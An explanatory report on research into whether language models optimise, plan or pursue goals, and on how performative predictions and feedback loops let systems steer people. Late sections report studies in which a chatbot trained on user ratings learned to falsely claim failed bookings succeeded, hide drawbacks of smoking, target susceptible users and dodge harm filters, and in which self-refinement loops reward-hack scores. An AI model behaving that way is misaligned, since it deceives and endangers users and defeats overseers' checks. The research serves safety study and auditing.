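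The boundary is hard to apply. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* criticises the guidelines for excluding optimisation systems while recognising optimisation as a possible objective. This is partly defensible, because an objective differs from a method for speeding up a calculation. But the guidelines also give a traditional chess program as an example of software outside the definition, because it applies fixed rules and has not learned from data. That program searches explicitly for high-scoring moves, so it is an optimiser under every definition in the previous table, yet the law counts a text generator as an AI system even though it may do no search at all.

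This makes some sense because the Act is concerned with software whose behaviour its programmers did not fully write down, and a chess program's rules can be read. But it means an auditor can't use the legal label to determine whether a system optimises. The guidelines come closer to the distinction between tools and agents where they explain that recommendations become decisions if software applies them automatically. Both kinds of output still fall within the definition, though. The Act's obligations depend mainly on how risky the use is, so most AI systems will face none. General-purpose models have separate rules.

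## Tests of whether a trained model searches or pursues goals

Researchers run two kinds of experiment to find out whether a trained model searches or pursues a goal. One kind examines the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes on the way to an output, for signs that it is improving a candidate answer or preparing for something it will write later. The other looks only at the model's behaviour and measures how well it can be predicted by assuming the model has a goal.

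### An optimiser inside a single pass

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "hot, cold; up, down; big", it will probably continue with "small". One explanation is that the network runs a small training algorithm as it reads, adjusting temporary numbers instead of weights. If so, the network contains a learned optimiser.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues looked for such an algorithm in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which they trained to predict sequences of numbers (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). Each sequence followed a different hidden rule, drawn at random, that turned each item into the next. A network therefore could not memorise the rule and had to estimate it from the items it had seen.

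A simplified version shows the calculation. Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2 and the rule is "multiply by Φ". The error of a guess Φ is

L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)².

At Φ = 0, the slope of this error is −40, so one step of gradient descent with step size 0.01 moves the guess to 0.4, which predicts 0.8 as the next number. The best guess is 0.5, which predicts 1.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of simplified attention, the component of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, can carry out such a step. They then trained one-layer networks, which learned to do almost exactly that. In deeper networks of the same kind, they could replace the 3,200 numbers in each unit of attention with a formula that used 16 and lose almost no accuracy. Ordinary transformers with three or seven attention layers improved over a sequence almost exactly as fast as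 three or seven steps of a faster version of the algorithm.

The group's earlier work on the same idea had drawn several objections. One step of gradient descent on a linear rule is a linear calculation, and a simplified attention layer can do little else, so the match is less surprising than it sounds. Two programs can also make equally good predictions by different methods. And when a prompt lists France with Paris and England with London, the examples only indicate that the task is to name capitals. A language model has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so it is unclear what error gradient descent would be reducing.

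The 2023 experiments partly address this. The networks were trained only to predict the next item, as language models are, and the researchers tuned their comparison algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks. They also trained probes, which are small models that estimate a particular quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. But the experiments did not involve language, and von Oswald and colleagues call their result a toy model of learned optimisation that needs more work outside controlled settings.

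This is optimisation in the same sense as ordinary training, since the network improves one estimate by following a gradient and does not compare several options. The objective is the error on the sequence so far, so nothing in the process refers to events outside the sequence.

The same line of work has since produced language models with an optimiser built in. The network described by von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, has a layer that solves a least-squares problem at every word. It stores pairs of cues and contents from the text so far, then finds the Φ that minimises

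½ Σ (content − Φ · cue)² + a penalty on large Φ.

In the example, this would give a value just below 0.5 straight away. The layer uses a standard method that improves an approximate solution until the error is small enough, so it takes more steps on some texts than on others.

The researchers trained versions with 140 million, 440 million and one billion weights. These predicted unseen text better than several other designs with the same overall structure, but needed more computation per word. Transformers were still better at recalling details from earlier in the text.

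MesaNet is therefore an exception to the rule that a single pass has no search built into it. Programmers wrote its optimiser and can read the optimiser's objective, so it is not a learned optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Few people would consider the network dangerous for fitting a table of cues to a paragraph. Finding an optimiser inside a model is a reason to check what it optimises, which may be something harmless.

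### Looking ahead in games

Games offer a cleaner test than text because the rules fix which moves are possible. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that a network trained on chess had learned to look ahead, meaning that it represents later moves when it chooses the current one. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites a study of planning in games where the player moves blocks.

This is evidence of a plan, but not necessarily of a search. A strong chess player who recognises a familiar checkmate may see the whole sequence without considering alternatives. To show search, researchers would also need to find alternative lines of play inside the network and something that scores them. They could then raise the score of a line the network would otherwise reject and check whether its move changes.

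### Planning a word ahead

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found a plan of this kind in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A pattern of activity that stood for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme. When the researchers altered such patterns, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

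Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that make room for the later one. Predicting a model's future words from its activations is not enough to show planning. If a model always prints the even numbers in order, a probe could predict its output far ahead although the model plans nothing. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

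Their simplest test checked whether models from the Qwen-3 family chose correctly between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" only if the model is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

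They then changed the features, or patterns of activity, that represented the planned word. Switching these off made the models worse at the "an" cases, and multiplying them by five made failing models much better. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights also responded to these changes, so they had the beginnings of the same mechanism although they often failed the test.

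The feature for "accountant" influences the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features, such as one for saying "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features to leave only the direct effect, the intervention worked much less well. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature happens to make "an" more likely directly.

The model plans in one step, choosing a word and adjusting the word before it. A search might have compared "an accountant" with "a bookkeeper", but the experiment gives no sign that the model did this.

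Longer plans were rare. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines of couplets, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. But when the researchers pushed the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, they did some planning, and larger models did more. So a model's failure to plan in one task is weak evidence that it cannot plan.

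Other studies from this year disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, in rhymes and in answers to questions. *Where's the Plan?* examines where in the text the relevant information sits. The end of a couplet's first line is a natural place to plan the second, and the models did hold suitable information there. But most of them, including every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion weights, did not use it and relied throughout on the last word of the first line. That would fit a learned shortcut in which the model looks back at "grab it" when a rhyme is due and picks a word that sounds similar.

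The signs of planning also fade quickly for words further ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in later words two models' activations could explain, and found that this share dropped sharply with distance. The share rose as the context grew, to nearly 80% in one model and nearly 100% in the other. But this shows only that later words became predictable, which can happen without planning. For example, if someone has written half the alphabet, the remaining letters are easy to predict even if the writer is only thinking of the next one.

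### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Most behavioural measures start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They imagine an agent that prefers outcomes with higher utility U but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, it chooses action a in situation s with probability

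p_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · expected U),

where β sets how reliably it picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random. The score of a real system with n options is how much better this imaginary agent predicts it than random guessing does:

score = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)].

Take a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it always goes to the cheese, a very large β predicts every move, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½, or 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives the same 80%, and the score is

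0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, while one that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to such scores to distinguish avoiding from seeking. Ten independent choices of this kind could score up to 10 bits, so totals from tests of different lengths are not directly comparable.

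Any behaviour, even twitching on the ground, maximises some utility function, so the measure lets the utility function U depend only on variables that the researcher chooses, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If those variables include the system's own actions, some utility function will again fit any behaviour, and every predictable system gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

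This is a particular problem for tools such as chatbots, which produce only text. A researcher would have to choose a later outcome, such as whether the user buys a product or comes back the next day. MacDermott and colleagues mention a similar case, a recommender system suspected of trying to change its users' preferences. But their method requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which for a chatbot would mean trying many versions on real people or on a good simulation of them.

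One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. A test can therefore find evidence of a goal about next week without running for a week, provided that the researcher measures everything in tomorrow's state through which the system could affect next week.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because more policies then succeed by accident, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. They warn that a low score can mean the researcher measured the wrong variable, and that a system's score can change with its circumstances.

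### Comparing effort with ability

A model may do badly because it lacks the necessary skill, or because it does not use the skill it has. The measure in Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tries to separate the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model's towers average 16 cm. If its measured skills would allow an average of 17 cm, it scores 0.5. A model whose skills allow only 16 cm would score 1 for the same average.

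The researchers gave models a simulated set of three to five blocks and four tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them with an unreliable ruler.
- Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan two such towers and build them, while a fifth of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

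To estimate ability, they tested each step separately, such as measuring one block or following a given plan. They then simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. They seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the difference was within the margin of error. Most other models fell clearly short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

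Models ranked in a similar order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. Separate tests showed that longer prompts did not account for most of the gap.

These models are now old, but the method is still useful. A low score is not necessarily reassuring, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its prompt. They note that training may have taught models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model could therefore score low because it was following another learned preference, and the test would not identify that preference.

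### Detecting the kind of training

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* asks which of two sources a system's behaviour more probably came from. In one version, researchers generate some policies at random and others by choosing random rewards and finding a nearly optimal policy for them. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

G(π) = P(π | chosen to earn rewards) / P(π | chosen at random).

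If the two sources are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of being the rewarded kind, then G = 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Xu and Rivera trained such classifiers on 10,000 artificial worlds with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies that kept more states within reach looked more goal-directed, which fits the theory that keeping options open is useful for many different goals.

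They then tried to extend the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on the error in one random word of each text and others on the error in every word, as a rough equivalent of rare and frequent rewards. A classifier using the activations could distinguish the two groups, even after training on a different set of mathematics problems.

This is some evidence that training leaves detectable traces. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because nothing shows that a model trained on one word per text pursues goals more than a model trained on every word. The classifier may only have learned to tell the two training methods apart.

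### Whether there is a fact to measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard) tests these measures with variations on the mouse. In a grid without cheese, a mouse wandering about is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. If a "cheese-craving stone" replaces the mouse, staying still is the best it can do. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is equally good for a mouse that collects black holes.

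These cases are weaker objections than they seem. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 when a system cannot affect the outcome, and they interpret this as a lack of evidence, not as proof that no goal exists. For the stone, Everitt and colleagues' fraction becomes zero divided by zero. An undefined score is reasonable here because the stone has no abilities to use.

The case is harder when two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' model treats everything except the system under test as part of a fixed environment, so it does not cover rivals who react to one another. Methods from game theory can handle such rivals, but the calculations quickly become too large. This is a serious limitation for agents that bargain, trade or work in teams.

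The philosophers also ask how anyone could tell whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. No finite set of observations rules out every alternative, but a researcher usually needs to separate only a few, and can set up a situation where those few would lead to different behaviour. A yellow ball would distinguish a mouse that wants yellow things from one that wants cheese. Likewise, a researcher can give a programming model a test that contains a mistake to find out whether it aims to write working code or to pass tests.

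For their last argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a network. But it may have failed only because it used raw weights. Swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so raw weights are a poor place to look. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations instead and had more success.

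The philosophers want researchers to state the assumptions behind each measure and to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. They do not want researchers to stop using the measures.

### Checking actions against a model's own beliefs

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They accept that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is goal-directed, since the system may act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a marked goal in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and tried to read its beliefs about the grid from its activations.

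The model made the best available move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model was also biased towards keys. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. This is a small example of a preference that came from training and not from any instruction.

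A probe recovered a blurred map from the activations, with about 70% of squares correct. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the recovered map. This suggests that many mistakes came from errors in the model's internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement must be chance, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better (87%) than the recovered map (83%), so the probe missed some information that the model used.

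Another probe tried to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations. It identified the next move 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. It recovered the next five moves in only about 7% of cases, and did so better from the activations before the reasoning. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but it is weak evidence of a plan, and a learned habit of heading in one direction could explain part of the result.

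The researchers could change the model's moves by editing its activations only when they edited every layer at once. They therefore have not shown that the model uses the information where the probes found it. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this is not yet evidence of planning.

### What a result would justify saying about a deployed model

If an auditor finds a process inside a chatbot that improves or compares options, the auditor can say that the model optimises something on inputs like those tested. Whether this matters depends on the objective. A process that fits a rule to the prompt ends once the model has answered, but one that scores replies by what the user will do afterwards would undermine Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to deceive.

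A high behavioural score instead supports the claim that a certain goal predicts the model's actions in the situations tested. If that goal was in the prompt, the result shows only that the model follows instructions well. The bias towards the useless key is closer to what an auditor should look for, because it persisted even though the task gave no reason for it. But it was a mild bias within one kind of puzzle, which falls well short of a lasting aim.

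The strength of a negative result depends on how many cases the auditor tried. If 1,000 independent tests show no sign of an unintended goal, the true rate of such signs could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). For a model that handles a million requests a day, that is up to 3,000 cases a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

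A negative result in one model also does not rule out planning, search or goal pursuit in a larger one. A study of "a" and "an" that tested only models with up to 1.7 billion weights would have found no planning. Most models in these experiments are open and have at most 70 billion weights, and researchers know much less about how the leading commercial systems work internally. A negative result for the network also does not rule out search or goal pursuit in its written reasoning or the scaffold around it.

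The evidence modestly favours tools. In the open models that researchers have examined, plans held only in the activations seem to cover a few words or moves. To carry out a scheme lasting hours, a model would probably have to use its written reasoning or stored notes, where people can look for the scheme. Those records are therefore worth keeping readable. The planning tests are also worth repeating on each new model, because planning has so far increased with model size.

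## Whether a system without goals can still steer the world

Tests that reveal what a model computes don't show what happens when people act on its answers. If the US Federal Reserve predicts a recession, firms build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. Levmore (2026) adds in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that even a factory owner who understands this effect has reason to hold back from building, because other owners will believe the forecast.

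Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a mathematical framework for such cases. In one of its examples, a bank's model estimates that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely.

A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct after people have reacted to it. If q(p) is the true chance of an event once someone has published the forecast p, a self-consistent forecast satisfies

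q(p) = p.

An event can have several self-consistent forecasts, or none.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, most readers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is above 50%, readers hurry to the bank and the chance is 98%. A forecast of either 10% or 98% would therefore be accurate once published.

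They do not score equally well, though. A common measure of error is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected errors are

forecast of 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

forecast of 98%: 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² ≈ 0.02.

The forecast of 98% has the smaller error because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If the newspaper tries several versions of the model and keeps the one whose published forecasts are most accurate, it will tend to keep a version that causes runs. This can happen even if no version prefers a run and the editors don't realise what they are selecting.

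How far accuracy narrows the choice between self-consistent forecasts depends on their probabilities. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is the same at 10% and 90% and higher at 60%, so choosing among the three by accuracy would rule out only 60%.

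Scoring forecasts after publication can also favour a forecast that is slightly wrong. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a published forecast of p makes a candidate's chance of winning q(p) = 0.65 + 0.1p. (These numbers are invented, but Perdomo and colleagues use a rule of the same form in a coin-tossing example.) The only self-consistent forecast is about 72.2%, with an expected error of 0.2006. A forecast of 75% raises the true chance only to 72.5%, yet its expected error is lower, at 0.2000, because the result has become slightly more certain and this outweighs the forecast's inaccuracy.

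The slope of the expected error shows why:

slope = 2(p − q) + q′ · (1 − 2p),

where q′ is how fast the true chance rises with the forecast. The term 2(p − q) moves the forecast towards the truth. The term q′ · (1 − 2p) favours forecasts that make the event easier to predict, and it vanishes if publication has no effect.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small, but it is impractical because it must penalise mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

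### Training on fixed records

Training on past records does not involve the term that rewards influence. Suppose the newspaper's developers have records of 1,000 banks, 100 of which suffered runs. They minimise the average of (p − y)² over these records, and each y is fixed at 0 or 1 whatever the model outputs. The slope is 2(p − 0.1), so training moves the forecast to 10%. As in next-word prediction, a forecast's effects do not improve its score.

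The model can still cause a run by accident. If the records come from a panicky decade in which 60% of banks had runs, the model will forecast 60%, and publishing that forecast raises the chance to 98%. If the developers then retrain the model on the results, the forecast moves to 98% and stays there. If they had started with records from a calm decade, the forecast would have stayed at 10%. Each round of training only fits the latest records, so the initial records determine the final forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way could be safer, since nothing selects one self-consistent forecast over another to serve a goal.

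Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a forecast above one half for a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere and cuts the chance of a jam to 20%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 90%. No forecast then matches the chance it produces, and a model retrained every week would alternate between forecasting 20% and 90%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model affects people only slightly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to many more problems and to ordinary learning algorithms. For generative models trained partly on their own output, *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, cites a proof that retraining settles if the share of generated data is small enough.

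### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019) is about a machine designed to predict anything. The people around it disagree about whether it will start to bring about what it predicts. The machine learns by something like gradient descent, which doesn't compare the futures that different predictions would cause, so it isn't searching for self-fulfilling prophecies, though it may still arrive at one.

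The danger is greater if the machine contains many competing strategies and gives more weight to those with the best record. A strategy then gains the most weight from a prediction that is both self-fulfilling and surprising, because the others will have predicted something else. Similarly, in an assassination market, someone can bet that a person will die and then arrange the death.

A predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions without understanding its own position. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor with only a rough, outside view of itself. It might classify itself as a very accurate forecaster and infer that whatever it predicts will probably happen, so any prediction would seem to confirm itself. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) likewise points out that an oracle's advice can be self-fulfilling even if the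 oracle is unaware of its situation.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to score an answer only if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system of this kind a counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, people shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

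R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the software hid the answer and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the outcome F. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it cannot gain by influencing them. Its best answer is what would happen if nobody read it. For the newspaper's bank that would be 10%, assuming that depositors stay calm when they hear nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Once investors had read a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the actual profit after publication was 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have matched the profit after publication. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published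 ones, so the predictions users read were less accurate.

This loss matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask which dangers lie ahead want predictions that stop being true once someone acts on them. For example, "the dam will fail next spring if nobody reads this" is a useful answer.

A counterfactual oracle has other costs:

- It learns only from hidden answers. If the software hides one answer in 100, then 100,000 questions provide 1,000 training examples.
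- Someone has to go without each hidden answer, and nobody may put the same question to another oracle. Otherwise the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's reply.
- Software has to be able to check the outcome. An oracle can learn whether a drug works only if doctors still test the drug when the answer is hidden.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world. This avoids withholding real answers, but the model has to predict correctly what would happen without them.

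Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. A five-bit answer allows only 32 choices, which leaves little room for manipulation but also limits what users can learn. It also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, since a single "yes" can start a bank run.

Another approach is to forecast the outcome for each way people might react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If the authorities act whenever a forecast predicts an outbreak, and acting always prevents it, neither "outbreak" nor "no outbreak" can be right. But "an outbreak if you do nothing, none if you act" is correct whatever they do. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the reaction it mentions. It also doesn't help with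 the bank, because the reaction is itself the run, so "there will be a run if depositors rush to withdraw" is uninformative.

For a machine with competing strategies, the designers could pick at random from the best-performing 5%. No strategy's prophecy would then be certain to be published, but some answers would come from strategies less accurate than the best one. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold chooses among self-consistent answers.

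### Experiments on feedback loops

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when a learning system will change its own data to make prediction easier. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so predicting zero for both gave the lowest average error in the current round. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the average squared error at first and reduced the error later.

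Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn the cheat. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the models often learned it. The inner training had not changed, but the outer loop kept whichever copies had performed well, including those that had made their own task easier.

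Ordinary training did not always produce an agent that acted only for immediate reward. In one game, a selfish move gained the agent half a point at once but lost it a full point in the next round. An agent set to count only the current round should have been selfish every time. Yet in three of five runs with a standard method called Q-learning, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even with no outer loop. Its moves tended to repeat, so it credited the present move with points that the previous one had earned.

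The same outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service. In the simulation, seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the selection used the service less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that the outer loop increased them. The increase appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems may not reveal the problem.

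The proposed remedy was to move each copy to a different simulated environment at every step, so that another copy benefited from any change it had made. This mostly worked in the small tests but failed in the news service. A company that chooses between chatbot versions by how often users return to each is running a similar outer loop, usually without this safeguard.

A loop can also select outputs without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model writes a text, another scores it against written criteria and gives feedback, and the first revises the text in response. This cycle repeats without changing either model's weights. The scores can keep rising while the quality, as judged by people, stays flat or falls. The effect was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and it depended on how much of the earlier exchange both models could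 see, which the scaffold's designer controls. This loop affected only a text, but if the feedback were readers' clicks, the same process would select for effects on readers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a feedback loop that passes through users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same model played the users, except that GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one setting. In a trip-booking setting, the chatbot's booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error usually got a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks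 of harmful things that users were considering, such as taking up smoking, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation.

The chatbot also learned to single out users who rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. When only 2% of the simulated users did so, it encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. Standard tests for toxicity and for excessive agreement with users did not detect the change.

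Adding safety examples did little to fix this, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Harmful behaviour also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion weights. The experiment shows that training on reactions over just one or two exchanges can be enough to produce such behaviour, but not how common it would be in a product, because real users may react differently from simulated ones.

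### Navigation apps

Navigation apps are an everyday example of tools whose answers change what they measure, in this case traffic. In 2017, apps sent so many drivers through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used GPS records of real trips and routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom, then varied the share of drivers who followed the app from 0% to 100%. As more drivers followed the app in heavy traffic, they ended up on fewer roads:

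| City | Fall in the number of road segments used, from no drivers following the app to all of them |
|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8% to 14.3% |
| Milan | 3.8% to 6.9% |
| Rome | 9.7% to 14.3% |

The ranges cover the different services. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on motorways and other major roads rose from 18% to 36%.

The effect on total emissions was mixed. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. In Rome, the apps reduced emissions at first, but once enough drivers followed them, emissions rose above the no-app level, by up to 2.2% for Google Maps and 9.1% for Bing Maps. A service designed to save fuel showed a similar pattern, because the best route for one car can become a poor one when thousands take it. The simulation used typical traffic for the time of day, so it could not show how far an app with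 live data would correct itself. Cornacchia and colleagues also cite a simulation by Google Maps for Salt Lake City, in which its routes cut travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%.

There is also evidence from real roads. Google Research changed the app's routing in ten large American cities to relieve certain roads. The app then preferred routes that avoided those roads and took a similar time. Redirecting even a small fraction of trips measurably improved driving speeds across a city. The app still only displayed directions, which drivers could ignore.

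Governments have also begun to treat the display as an influence on traffic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports that France issued a decree in August 2022 intended to stop apps from encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads.

### Which part of the loop optimises

A navigation app normally optimises one driver's route at a time. It does not compare the traffic patterns that different recommendations would cause, so the crowding on main roads is a side effect that nothing selects. In Google's experiment, engineers chose an outcome for the whole city and changed the recommendations to reach it. The app and drivers together then steered traffic towards the engineers' goal.

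A model can have no goal even if the deployed system steers people, because that system also includes the model's users and whoever retrains or replaces it. The newspaper's model, for example, can be a plain predictor even if the editors' way of choosing versions favours bank runs.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the loop in which developers optimise a model, its release shifts the data, and the two steps repeat. If developers only fit each new model to the latest data, they optimise accuracy on those data, and any steering is a by-product. If they choose models by what happened after release, that choice also optimises the effect on people.

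To tell these cases apart, an auditor can ask what would change if people reacted differently. Suppose depositors began to ignore newspaper forecasts. A model trained on the same old records would still forecast 10%. But a newspaper that had kept the 98% version for its accuracy would drop it, because its forecasts would no longer cause the bank runs that made them accurate.

The two claims are harder to reconcile when training puts the selection into the weights. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues stored its learned habits in its weights and used different tactics with different users to earn the same thumbs-up. Freezing those weights would stop it from learning new tactics but not from using those it had already learned.

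## Harms that need no goal in the system

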